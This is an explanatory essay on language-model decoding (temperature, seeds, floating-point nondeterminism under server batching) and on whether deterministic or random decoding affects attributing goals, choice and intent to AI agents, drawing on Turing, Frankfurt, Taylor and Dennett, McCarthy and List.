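# Whether deterministic decoding bears on attributing goals and intent to AI systems

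## What are deterministic and random decoding, and why might they bear on goals?

A large language model continues text by adding one token at a time, where a token may be a whole word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a score for every token it could add, and a separate rule picks one. Engineers call this picking *decoding*. It can be deterministic, with the rule always taking the top-scoring token, so that the same input should give the same text on every run. It can also be random, with the scores setting each token's chance of being picked.

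Decoding matters to people outside engineering mainly because language models now run inside agents, programs that treat the model's output as commands, so that a few tokens can send an email, query a database or change a file. People describe agents as they describe one another, saying that an agent wanted to finish the task, tried to get round a restriction or meant to mislead. People have long disputed whether such descriptions of machines are literally true. Decoding adds a new question, because an engineer can switch a system between repeatable and random behaviour by changing one number. Does that change have any bearing on whether the system has goals or acts with intent?

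### How a model produces a token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the computation with a toy customer-support agent. The text so far is three tokens, "refund order please". The *forward pass*, the model's long chain of arithmetic, turns them into a list of numbers that summarises the context. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own learned list of numbers. To score a candidate token, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant specific to that token. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the toy one has four. They stand for looking up the order (which scores 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0).

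Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet odds. A function called softmax converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the *temperature*. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) attributes the name to a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, where a hotter system is spread over more of its possible states. Raising T likewise spreads probability more evenly across the tokens, and lowering it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring ones.

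If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the token's probability. At temperature 0.5, the formula first doubles every score, which also doubles the gaps between them.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Token that a draw of 0.70 selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
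| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | First |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | Second |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | Second |

The last column shows how *sampling* works. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. At temperature 1, the first token covers the stretch up to 0.665 and the second covers the stretch from there to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 selects the second. At temperature 0.5, the first token's stretch reaches 0.867, so the same draw selects the first.

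*Greedy decoding* always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. As T approaches zero, the probability softmax gives that token approaches one, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero". (Programs handle T = 0 as a special case because the formula divides by T.) Many systems that do sample discard unlikely tokens first, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely ones or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold. They still draw at random from the tokens that remain.

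The chosen token then joins the context, and the computation runs again, so one draw can alter everything after it. At temperature 1, the toy agent's scores give a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order and 0.202 to escalating the case. With the same customer, message and model, the agent looks up the order every time under greedy decoding but escalates about one case in five under sampling. A real system uses several tokens for each command, but as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the runs diverge at the first token that differs.

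The forward pass has no random step. The same tokens and weights (the numbers learned in training) give the same scores if the arithmetic is done in the same way, although small numerical differences can occur in commercial services even at temperature zero. This is also true of "reasoning" models. The reasoning they write out before answering is a longer string of tokens produced by the same loop, and variation in it isn't evidence of a hidden mechanism that tries out thoughts at random.

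### What a seed fixes

The random numbers used in decoding usually come from a *pseudo-random number generator* rather than a physically random source. The generator is a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Research code routinely uses such generators. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026), a study of prompting methods, states that all its random numbers are pseudo-random and gives the seed for its language-model tests as 0.

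Suppose a seed makes the generator's first number 0.70. At temperature 1, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, every run with that seed will select the second token, even though that token's probability is still 0.245. The seed determines where on the line the draw lands, but it isn't part of the softmax formula, so the model computes the same three probabilities under any seed.

Hydari and Iqbal extend the point to whole texts by induction. If two copies of a model have the same context and the same generator state, they compute the same probabilities, take the same draw and add the same token, so they enter the next step in matching states. The tutorial includes a script that does this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, sampling at temperature 0.8. The output is a sample from a distribution until someone sets the seed, which makes it a function of the inputs and a sampled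 run as repeatable as a greedy one.

### Determinism, reproducibility, predictability and randomness

"Deterministic" and "random" are therefore slippery words here, and at least four different ideas hide behind them.

Determinism, as philosophers use the word, is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't make this thesis true, and if it is true, even a model that samples its outputs has only one possible future, however its engineers choose the seed. Writers on AI often use the word to make a narrower claim about a particular system. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) defines a deterministic system as one whose prior states and rules wholly determine its state at any time, and offers a language model at temperature zero as an example. The definition is reasonable, but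 it also covers a sampling model with a fixed seed, because the seed is part of the prior state.

A program is reproducible if running it again with the same input, seed, software and hardware produces the same output. Reproducibility depends a good deal on record-keeping. Even a decoder that took its random draws from radioactive decay would be reproducible if someone had logged the draws and could feed them back in.

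Predictability depends on the observer, and an output can be completely determined by rules that an observer cannot work out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the answer to an untried number. A language model at temperature zero is similarly unpredictable to nearly everyone, because they can find out what it will write only by running it. Random decoding, meanwhile, can be easy to predict. At temperature 0.1, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.99995. The decoder still draws at random, but an observer who guesses the first token will almost always be right.

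Finally, calling a process random may mean that it involves real chance, or only that it looks patternless to people who lack some piece of information. A pseudo-random generator is random only in the second sense. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows that the choice between these senses changes what one says about a model. On a literal reading, a sampling model is a deterministic machine whose output depends on the prompt and on whatever sets the seed. An idealized reading treats each token as a true chance event with the probabilities that the model computed. Suppose a model takes its seed from the clock and runs on a Tuesday, and we ask what its likeliest output would have been if the prompt had been different. On the literal reading, the answer changes if we also suppose that the run took place on Wednesday. Beckers regards such details as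 irrelevant and prefers the idealized reading because it fits what a language model is meant to be. That is a good reason to describe a model by its probabilities, but it doesn't make the chance real, since the clock still determined the draw.

### Goals, intent, free will and responsibility

Goals, intent, free will and responsibility also need to be distinguished. In the undemanding sense, something has a goal if its pursuit of some outcome explains how it behaves, as when a cat stalks a bird. Intent is acting in order to bring something about, rather than just causing or foreseeing it. A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt, but drills to remove the decay. Free will is some kind of control over one's own actions. Philosophers disagree about what kind, and compatibilists hold that people could have it even if determinism were true. Responsibility is being an appropriate target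 for praise or blame.

In ordinary life, a person or animal can have some of these four without having all of them. A cat hunting a bird has a goal, but nobody blames it for killing the bird. A two-year-old can take a toy on purpose, long before adults treat the child as fully responsible for taking it. Determinism, or chance, might therefore rule out one of the four without ruling out the others.

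In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent needs states that mean something to it, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. For Keshet, this is the free will that matters for responsibility, and language models lack it. A reader could accept all of this and still think that a language model has goals in the way a cat does. Keshet's comparison with a thermometer suggests a less generous view. A reading of 22°C tells us about the temperature only because we interpret it that way, and someone who sees language models similarly will think that their goals, too, exist only in our description of them. That claim is about meaning and does not depend on the decoder.

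### Mere mechanism, or dice

Where it matters, the choice of decoder raises two opposing worries about attributing goals to a system. A system that always produces the same text for the same input looks like a mere mechanism, and talk of what it wants seems to add nothing. With random sampling, the system might have produced something else, but its behavior looks like chance because the difference would have come from a random number unconnected to any reason for acting.

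Worries about both chance and mechanism are older than language models. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture in which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson added that "no mechanism could feel" pleasure at its successes.

Recent writers pay more attention to randomness in decoding. Keshet grants that variation between runs might look like choice among alternatives, but replies that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) compare a model with Sita, a New Yorker giving directions. Sita can choose among many wordings that all express the same thing, whereas the tokens a model samples from have no such common content,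 and some are meaningless fragments. At any temperature above zero, the same question can also get inconsistent answers on different occasions.

Randomness matters less to these arguments than it seems to. Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling and the variation it caused, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still deny that the model means anything, because their main grounds are how models break text into tokens and how training teaches them to predict the next one. Keshet lists greedy decoding among the methods the argument covers, and says outright that free will does not depend on indeterminism. Switching off sampling would therefore answer neither paper's argument, and would leave the model open to the objection about mechanism. *Moral Agency in Silico*, by contrast, sets the temperature to zero so that no random element can influence the decisions under study.

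The choice of decoding setting affects whether a system can have goals only if one of the two worries is sound and the other is not. If both are sound, the system cannot have goals under any setting, and if neither is sound, the choice of setting makes no difference.

### Turing's roulette wheel

Turing addressed the conflict in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, according to the memoir chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012). He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine whose behaviour is calculable in principle. If brains are such machines, a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain. He then raised the difficulty that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the program completely determines what the computer does.

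Turing suggested that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that people might really have free will but show no sign of it in their behaviour. In the second case, a machine that imitates them, however well, would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two. Either way, he said, the machine must *appear* to have free will, and designers could achieve this by making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added almost at once that real randomness was unnecessary, because designers can easily build machines that look random to anyone who doesn't know how they are built. In his 1950 paper, he had already suggested using the digits of pi in place of a die, and remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element.

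A language model with a pseudo-random generator is almost the machine Turing described. But he could substitute the digits of pi for radium only because he was asking how the machine would appear. Someone who believes that free will requires real indeterminism would not accept the substitution, and Turing offered them no argument for it. He also did not think that radium would give a machine free will. In 1950 he noted that people sometimes said a computer with a random element had free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". In the broadcast he added that a random element, real or apparent, does not solve the main problem of how to write the program.

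Turing did see a more modest use for randomness, in searching. Suppose a machine has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It can start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random until one fits, as 81 does. With the random method, it doesn't have to keep track of what it has tried. Turing thought this method was better when there are many solutions, as he expected in the search for behaviour that would satisfy a machine's teacher. The search has a goal even though every step is random, so random choice cannot rule out goals in all machines. The example is limited because the goal comes from an explicit test the programmer wrote, which stops the search when a number fits, and a language model's decoder contains no such test.

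The broadcast also addresses Ada Lovelace's objection to crediting machines with originality. Writing in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, she argued that it originated nothing because it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing accepted this as a description of how people used computers in 1951, but rejected the stronger claim that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order. He argued that a machine follows its orders, barring faults, but the people giving them need not foresee the results, just as a gardener need not understand germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. This reply depends on what the programmer could foresee and doesn't require randomness, so it applies to a model under greedy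 decoding as much as to one that samples.

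## Are deployed systems ever fully reproducible?

A model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same question, even though greedy decoding has no random step. The differences come from how computers add numbers, and other users' requests to the same server can trigger them.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store floating-point numbers in a fixed number of bits and round off whatever doesn't fit. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. FP16, also 16 bits, is somewhat more precise, and the 32-bit FP32 is far more precise.

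*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to illustrate how the order of addition can change the result. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is 1.0078125. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds back to 1 because it is closer to 1 than to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again for the same reason. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. In FP32 both orders give the same result for this sum, but the order still affects the last digit when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

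A forward pass contains many sums, some with thousands of terms. The GPUs that run language models split a long sum into parts, work on the parts at the same time and then combine them. The software chooses the split to suit the size and shape of the job, which depends on traffic because a server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a *batch*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, by the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, explains that the same prompt can produce a different output because the server has grouped it with a different number of other requests. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the order of addition.

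### From a last digit to a different text

Most of these differences come to nothing. Suppose the leading token has score z₁ and a rival has score z₂, and a different order of addition shifts the two scores by d₁ and d₂. The rival overtakes the leader exactly when

d₂ − d₁ > z₁ − z₂

or in words, when it gains more than the leader's lead. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, derive this condition and find that the size of the lead is what matters in practice. In the small model they traced most closely, rounding error built up by about the same amount whether or not the output changed. The outputs that changed were mostly those with a near-tie at the top.

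Yuan and colleagues show one such near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the two answers diverged from there.

Flips like this affect few tokens but many answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a small model answer school maths problems one at a time and then in batches of 32. About 0.65% of tokens flipped (197 of roughly 30,000). The answers averaged 119 tokens, and if each token independently has a 0.65% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in an answer of that length is 1 − 0.9935¹¹⁹, or about 54%. This is close to the 53.8% of answers that diverged in the experiment.

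The study by Yuan and colleagues is the most thorough on how hardware and batch size affect a model's performance under greedy decoding. They ran four models in twelve settings, using every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They tested one of these, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero. The accuracy of the two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points in BF16.

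The 9% figure is partly due to the small size of the test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, more than 90% of the same reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, but most of the individual gains and losses cancelled out, so its accuracy varied by only about one point.

A difference in number format alone can cause outputs to diverge. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on six models, using the same hardware. Each format reproduced its own output exactly, but 49–100% of prompts gave different texts in the two formats, depending on the model and the task. This can easily happen in a real service, where one server may run a model in BF16 and another in FP16 because of a default setting nobody thought about.

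Outputs can differ in text but still give the same result. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of programming problems in BF16 and FP16, the two formats produced identical text for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% both programs passed the tests or both failed. Results were less stable in maths, where the model solved 9 out of 100 problems only in BF16 and another 10 only in FP16, although its overall scores were similar (27% and 28%).

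Strictly speaking, this variation is not random. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every sequence alone twice as a control, and no token changed between the two runs. They describe the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise. Other people's requests determine which path the computation takes, so the variation looks random to a customer who can't see the server's other traffic.

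Sampling with a fixed seed can still produce different outputs. The seed can fix the random draw, but a rounding difference between runs slightly changes the probabilities, so a draw near the boundary between two tokens may select a different one.

### What it costs to remove the variation

Engineers can get rid of most or all of this variation if they are willing to pay for it.

| Remedy | Cost | Variation that remains |
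|---|---|---|
| Run everything in FP32 | About twice the memory and time of BF16 | 2.2% of MATH500 answers diverge (Yuan and colleagues) |
| LayerCast: store weights in BF16, calculate in FP32 | More memory than BF16, but 34% less than full FP32 | Under 3.4% of answers diverge (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Add in the same order whatever the batch size | About 34% slower on average in SGLang | None in the developers' tests (LMSYS) |
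| Recalculate the final scores in FP32 only when the top two nearly tie | Under 4% slower | 37% of maths answers differ between BF16 and FP16, down from 59% (Du and colleagues) |
| Train the model to widen the gap between its top two scores | 2.9 points of accuracy | 38.1% of answers diverge, down from 53.8% (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) |

The third remedy gives full reproducibility under changing load. In tests of 50 trials each, SGLang's normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while its deterministic mode always produced only one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so even a sampled answer stays the same whatever else the server is doing. Because the mode is slower, the developers recommend it mainly for debugging and for research that others need to repeat.

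The two remedies that seem less demanding are only partial. The selective recalculation tested by Du and colleagues stopped helping once the batch size reached 8, which a busy server would easily exceed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's training method penalises a model whenever its top two scores are too close. This made near-ties rarer, but the remaining flips occurred at gaps no smaller than before, because training does not change the hardware's rounding.

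All these experiments used small models, with at most about 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. The mechanism should still apply, because those systems also add rounded numbers on parallel hardware.

### What customers can set in late 2026

People who use the leading models through a company's servers have less control over decoding than the textbook account suggests. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's main programming interfaces, lists the seed setting as deprecated, which means developers should stop relying on it. OpenAI offers only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling with a seed and warns that "determinism is not guaranteed". The page gives a temperature range of 0 to 2, but notes that support for settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. For instance, the forum thread *Temperature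 in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that a developer got after requesting a temperature of 0.1, stating that GPT-5 accepted only the default of 1.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out temperature and the two settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, and warns that some values cause an error. The software developer Simon Willison reported in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* that this smaller model no longer supports the same three settings. Judging from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Google Cloud's *content generation parameters*, in a version from September 2025, describes responses under greedy decoding (temperature zero) as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible.

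A customer of Claude Fable 5.2 can't switch the model to greedy decoding. Anthropic presumably could, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose how to run it. Whoever runs the servers often decides whether a model's behaviour is repeatable or random.

### The argument from server load

These engineering details are a problem for the view that a system has goals only if it always does the same thing when given the same input. Suppose an agent answers customers using greedy decoding in BF16. At night the server handles each request alone, and the agent would respond to a given message the same way every time. At noon the batch size keeps changing, and the same message sometimes leads to a different action, even though the weights and decoding rule are the same. The view implies that the agent has goals at night but not at noon, and that the operator could restore them by turning on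 a deterministic mode.

The opposite view is no more plausible. If repeating itself makes a system a mere mechanism without goals, then an agent would gain goals when heavy server load made its outputs vary.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small model's scores on one type of GPU when it processed a text alone and in a batch. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half the steps. With texts of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing, apparently because the software added numbers in the same order either way. It is hard to believe that a model could gain or lose a goal because its text was 128 tokens longer and a GPU library handled the new length differently.

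A defender could reply that having goals may well depend on circumstances. A person under general anaesthetic isn't trying to do anything, even though the drug needn't alter a single memory. But the anaesthetic matters because it stops the person from perceiving, planning and acting. A change in batch size alters the last digits of some scores and usually leaves the chosen token the same. The defender needs to explain why such a change should matter to goals, and appealing to reproducibility alone doesn't explain it.

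A better reply is that the noon test was unfair, because reproducibility requires the same output only under the same conditions, including the same batch. If the batch is held fixed, the agent repeats itself at noon too. The criterion then no longer depends on the time of day, but a sampling model with a recorded seed also meets it, as does almost any ordinary computer program, including a payroll system. So the criterion either varies with things that seem irrelevant to goals or hardly distinguishes one program from another.

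One could also require only the same *result*, ignoring differences in wording. This weaker criterion is more plausible, and most of the programming problems in the study by Du and colleagues would meet it, but it no longer tests whether decoding is deterministic. A model that samples can reach the same result by a different route each time, and a greedy model can give different results, as happened on the 19 maths problems whose answers changed between right and wrong.

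The argument counts only against treating reproducibility as a sign that a system has goals or lacks them. It has no force against someone who thinks that no computer has goals, because that view doesn't depend on whether outputs are reproducible. Keshet's comparison of a language model with a thermometer, whose reading means something only to us, doesn't depend on how requests are batched either. The argument also doesn't address determinism in the philosophers' sense, where the state of the world fixes everything that happens later. If determinism in this sense is true, other customers' requests are fixed along with the agent's reply. Rounding errors therefore don't provide the open future that some people think agency needs, unless something undetermined lies behind them.

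## If the output is fixed in advance, can the system still choose?

Suppose an operator uses deterministic inference, so that the customer-support agent always gives the same output for the same input, and the agent responds to a customer's message by looking up their order. The agent also had a tool for escalating the case, and the model gave that option a score. But given that message, those weights and greedy decoding, the agent was always going to look up the order, so it is natural to conclude that it never chose to.

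Philosophers have a general version of this thought. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Nobody can alter the distant past or the laws, so nobody can do anything other than what they do. If a choice requires the ability to do otherwise, nobody ever makes one. Some compatibilists answer by denying that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense, but according to *No Easy Compatibilism*, many philosophers find that denial too hard to accept. In the support agent's case, the context and the seed correspond to the past, and the weights and the decoding rule correspond to the laws.

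The argument is about choice, but it may also apply to goals. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that when economists explain a purchase by what the shopper wanted, they assume that the shopper had several options, evaluated them and picked one. The evaluation can be quick and instinctive, but there must be options to evaluate. If List is right, goals can't explain the behaviour of a system that never has alternatives.

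Most philosophers think the argument fails somewhere. In a survey List cites, almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists. They disagree about where it fails.

### Golf, chess and nearby circumstances

The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a short putt and insisting that he could have holed it, with conditions "as they precisely were". Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, analyse such claims using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. On their analysis, Austin could have holed the putt if he holes it in at least one world in some set X, so whether his claim is true depends on which worlds X contains.

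If determinism is true and the set X contains only worlds identical to ours up to the stroke, X has only one member, in which Austin misses. If X is very wide, it includes worlds in which a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, so nearly anyone could have holed the putt. Taylor and Dennett want a set in between, containing worlds very similar to the actual one. Austin's remark that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have holed the putt gives them some support. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a blog commentary on their essay, notes that any further putt takes place in slightly different conditions, so the experiments would be irrelevant if only the exact conditions counted.

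Taylor and Dennett's main illustration is a computer playing chess. Information Philosopher's critical commentary *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes the passage from the 2002 version of their essay. The chess programs use a pseudo-random generator at certain choice points, so one game differs from the next. But the generator produces the same digits each time the computer reboots. If someone restarts the computer and runs the same program, "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out".

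When deterministic chess programs play a series of games, every move is fixed in advance, but Philosophical Disquisitions explains that each game is still evidence of what a program can do. Suppose two programs each lose a game by missing a checkmate in two moves. Over hundreds of other games, one finds nearly every such mate, while the other never looks more than one move ahead. It is sensible to say that the first program could have won the game it lost, but false to say this of the second. Someone who considers only what could have happened under exactly the same conditions has to say that neither could have won, and so loses a distinction that any chess player would want to make.

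Information Philosopher objects that a computer drawing on real quantum randomness would not repeat its games. That is correct, and Taylor and Dennett mention a Geiger counter as a source of such randomness. The example still holds, because a Geiger counter would not make the weaker program look further ahead.

The same broad reading applies to a language model under greedy decoding. Some of the maths problems described earlier were answered correctly in one number format and incorrectly in the other. The change of format is a very small difference in circumstances, so on this broad reading, a model that failed such a problem could have solved it.

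Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, thinks this is too easy. People who fear that determinism takes away their freedom worry about what they could have done in the actual situation, and it's little comfort to hear that they would have acted differently in another one. She also argues that the analysis misreads the word "could". A golfer with no skill may hole the putt by luck in some nearby world. That makes it true that he *might* have holed it, but when we say that a good golfer *could* have holed it, we credit him with an ability. On her account, Austin, who missed his putt, still had at that moment and in the actual world an ability that made success likely if he tried.

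Steward's version is better for machines. A model that picks answers to multiple-choice questions by an irrelevant feature of their wording will be right in many nearby possible worlds, but that doesn't show it could have worked out the answer. Her version also still applies under greedy decoding, because a system has its abilities both during and between runs, and the decoding rule needn't remove them. Steward is an incompatibilist and argues elsewhere that nothing could be an agent in a deterministic world, but one can accept her account of abilities without accepting that conclusion.

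### What an outcome depends on

Taylor and Dennett also argue against the idea that nobody in a deterministic universe really causes anything because the universe's initial conditions settled everything. They separate two parts of our ordinary notion of a cause. Suppose Betty trips Arthur and he falls. Her tripping him was *sufficient* for the fall if he falls in every similar world in which she trips him. It was *necessary* if he stays upright in every similar world in which she doesn't. Determinism concerns sufficiency, since it implies that the complete state of the early universe was enough to bring about Arthur's fall. It implies very little about what the fall depended on, and the fall still depended on Betty tripping him.

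Likewise, the support agent's weights, context and decoding settings were together sufficient to produce the lookup. To find out why the agent looked up the order, an engineer will change one thing at a time. If the agent still does a lookup when the customer has no order, the customer's problem wasn't the reason.

The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes experiments in which participants imagine that everything is determined. They tend to say that a person's actions would then not depend on her beliefs and values, but that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. If Taylor and Dennett are right, the first answer is a mistake, because beliefs can still cause actions when everything is determined. The second answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the participants would attribute goals to a computer, since everyone already agrees that computers have data and code.

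### Choice without alternatives

Other compatibilists don't require alternatives at all. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described an onlooker who wants a man to perform a certain act and will interfere with the man's brain if he shows any sign of deciding against it. The man decides to do it for his own reasons, so the onlooker never interferes. The man couldn't have done anything else, yet he seems fully responsible for what he did.

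An operator could easily build a similar arrangement for the support agent by installing a guard program that substitutes an order lookup for any other command. If the model produces the lookup itself, the guard does nothing, and the lookup has the same explanation as it would without the guard. The guard's presence can therefore hardly affect whether the agent was pursuing the customer's refund.

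Critics of Frankfurt reply that the man in his example had at least one alternative, since he could have begun to decide the other way. Under strict determinism, he lacked even that alternative. The example still supports the more modest claim that an alternative that plays no part in producing an act may not matter to how we explain the act.

Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said, when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, that he could do no other. We don't think him less free for that. List, however, thinks Luther was able to recant, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't willing to do. This seems right, and it means that Luther's case gives weaker support than Frankfurt's to the view that choice doesn't require alternatives.

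If having alternatives isn't what makes an act a choice, something else must be, and in a 1998 book John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed responsiveness to reasons. To apply their test, we hold fixed the process that produced an act and vary the reasons that bear on it. A shopkeeper who refunds a customer for a faulty kettle would keep the money if the kettle worked, whereas someone with a compulsion to hand over money would do it regardless. Only the shopkeeper's process responds to reasons, and it can do so even if determinism is true, because the test doesn't require two different acts in exactly the same circumstances.

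We can run a version of this test on the support agent under greedy decoding by telling it that the refund has already gone through, or that the customer has withdrawn the request, and seeing whether it still looks up the order. If its behaviour changes sensibly across many such variations, that is evidence of a process that responds to reasons. Passing wouldn't make the agent responsible on Fischer and Ravizza's account, which also requires that the process respond to some moral reasons and be the agent's own. But whether the decoder draws tokens at random has little bearing on the test or its likely result.

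### McCarthy's deterministic chooser

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted an account of choice simple enough to program. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits the process into two parts. One works out the available actions and what would follow from each, and the other picks the action whose consequences the system prefers. For two actions a₁ and a₂ in a situation s, the second part is

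Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the system prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that would follow from doing action a in situation s. In his example, greedy John can do one thing that leaves him with two million dollars or another that leaves him with one million. These results don't determine which he will do, so they describe a branching future. Adding the rules that John prefers more money and does whatever the function Choose returns makes his action certain.

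McCarthy thus places the alternatives inside the system's own calculation. John only has to represent taking the smaller sum, with a rough sketch of the relevant consequences, even if there is no open future in which he takes it. A fully deterministic machine can represent alternatives this way, and McCarthy says that chess programs do.

Behaviour alone doesn't qualify a system as making choices in McCarthy's sense. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer can store the right move for each in a table. A program that reads from the table will play exactly like one that compares possible moves, but McCarthy says it doesn't make choices. He says the same of frogs that snap at flies and people acting from trained habit, because they react directly to the situation. He suggested testing apes with a lever and a falling prize that bounces off six adjustable baffles towards the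 ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. An ape that learned on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

Greedy decoding resembles McCarthy's second part in picking the top item from a ranked list, but the two lists rank different things. A token's score measures how strongly the model favours it as the next piece of text, which needn't reflect how good the world would be after the agent acted on it. A token can score highly because the model compared consequences, in the forward pass or in its written reasoning, or because it learned to respond to such messages that way, as the frog does with flies. We cannot tell which from the decoding step alone. Under McCarthy's criterion, choice therefore depends on what happens before decoding, and a system that meets the criterion at temperature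 zero will not fail it merely because someone changes the temperature. McCarthy set aside cases in which a good strategy calls for randomising, as in some games.

McCarthy's account of how a machine chooses between options in pursuit of a goal seems to lack only an explanation of what makes one of the machine's numbers a preference. Many readers will feel that it sets too low a standard for free will. McCarthy half expected this, and allowed anyone who objects to the term on philosophical grounds to call it imitation free will.

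### Alternatives at the level of agents

List agrees with the incompatibilists that free will needs real alternatives, and thinks that deterministic systems can have them. He gives three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient:

- Intentional agency: the system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
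- Causal control: those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

He explains the last condition with a committee vote. His intention to vote yes causes his arm to go up if he wouldn't raise it without the intention and would still raise it with the intention in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to pass the first half of this test, because he would still have raised his arm if the pattern of firing had been slightly different.

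The second condition is the difficult one for a deterministic system. List's solution is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system, a view he had worked out for human beings in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011). A *microstate* is a complete description, such as the value of every bit in a computer. A *macrostate* is a coarser one, such as what an agent believes and wants. Many microstates can share a macrostate, and they may lead to different acts.

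The support agent illustrates this. In each row of the table, the agent is trying to settle a complaint and has registered that the customer wants a refund, so the macrostate is the same. The scores in the second row are invented, and the others come from the earlier toy example.

| Microstate | Decoding | What settles the act | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message reads "refund order please" | Greedy | Lookup scores 2.5, escalation 1.35 | Lookup |
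| Message reads "please refund order" | Greedy | Lookup scores 1.9, escalation 2.0 | Escalation |
| "refund order please", seed gives 0.30 | Sampling at temperature 1 | Lookup covers 0 to 0.637 | Lookup |
| "refund order please", seed gives 0.70 | Sampling at temperature 1 | Escalation covers 0.637 to 0.839 | Escalation |

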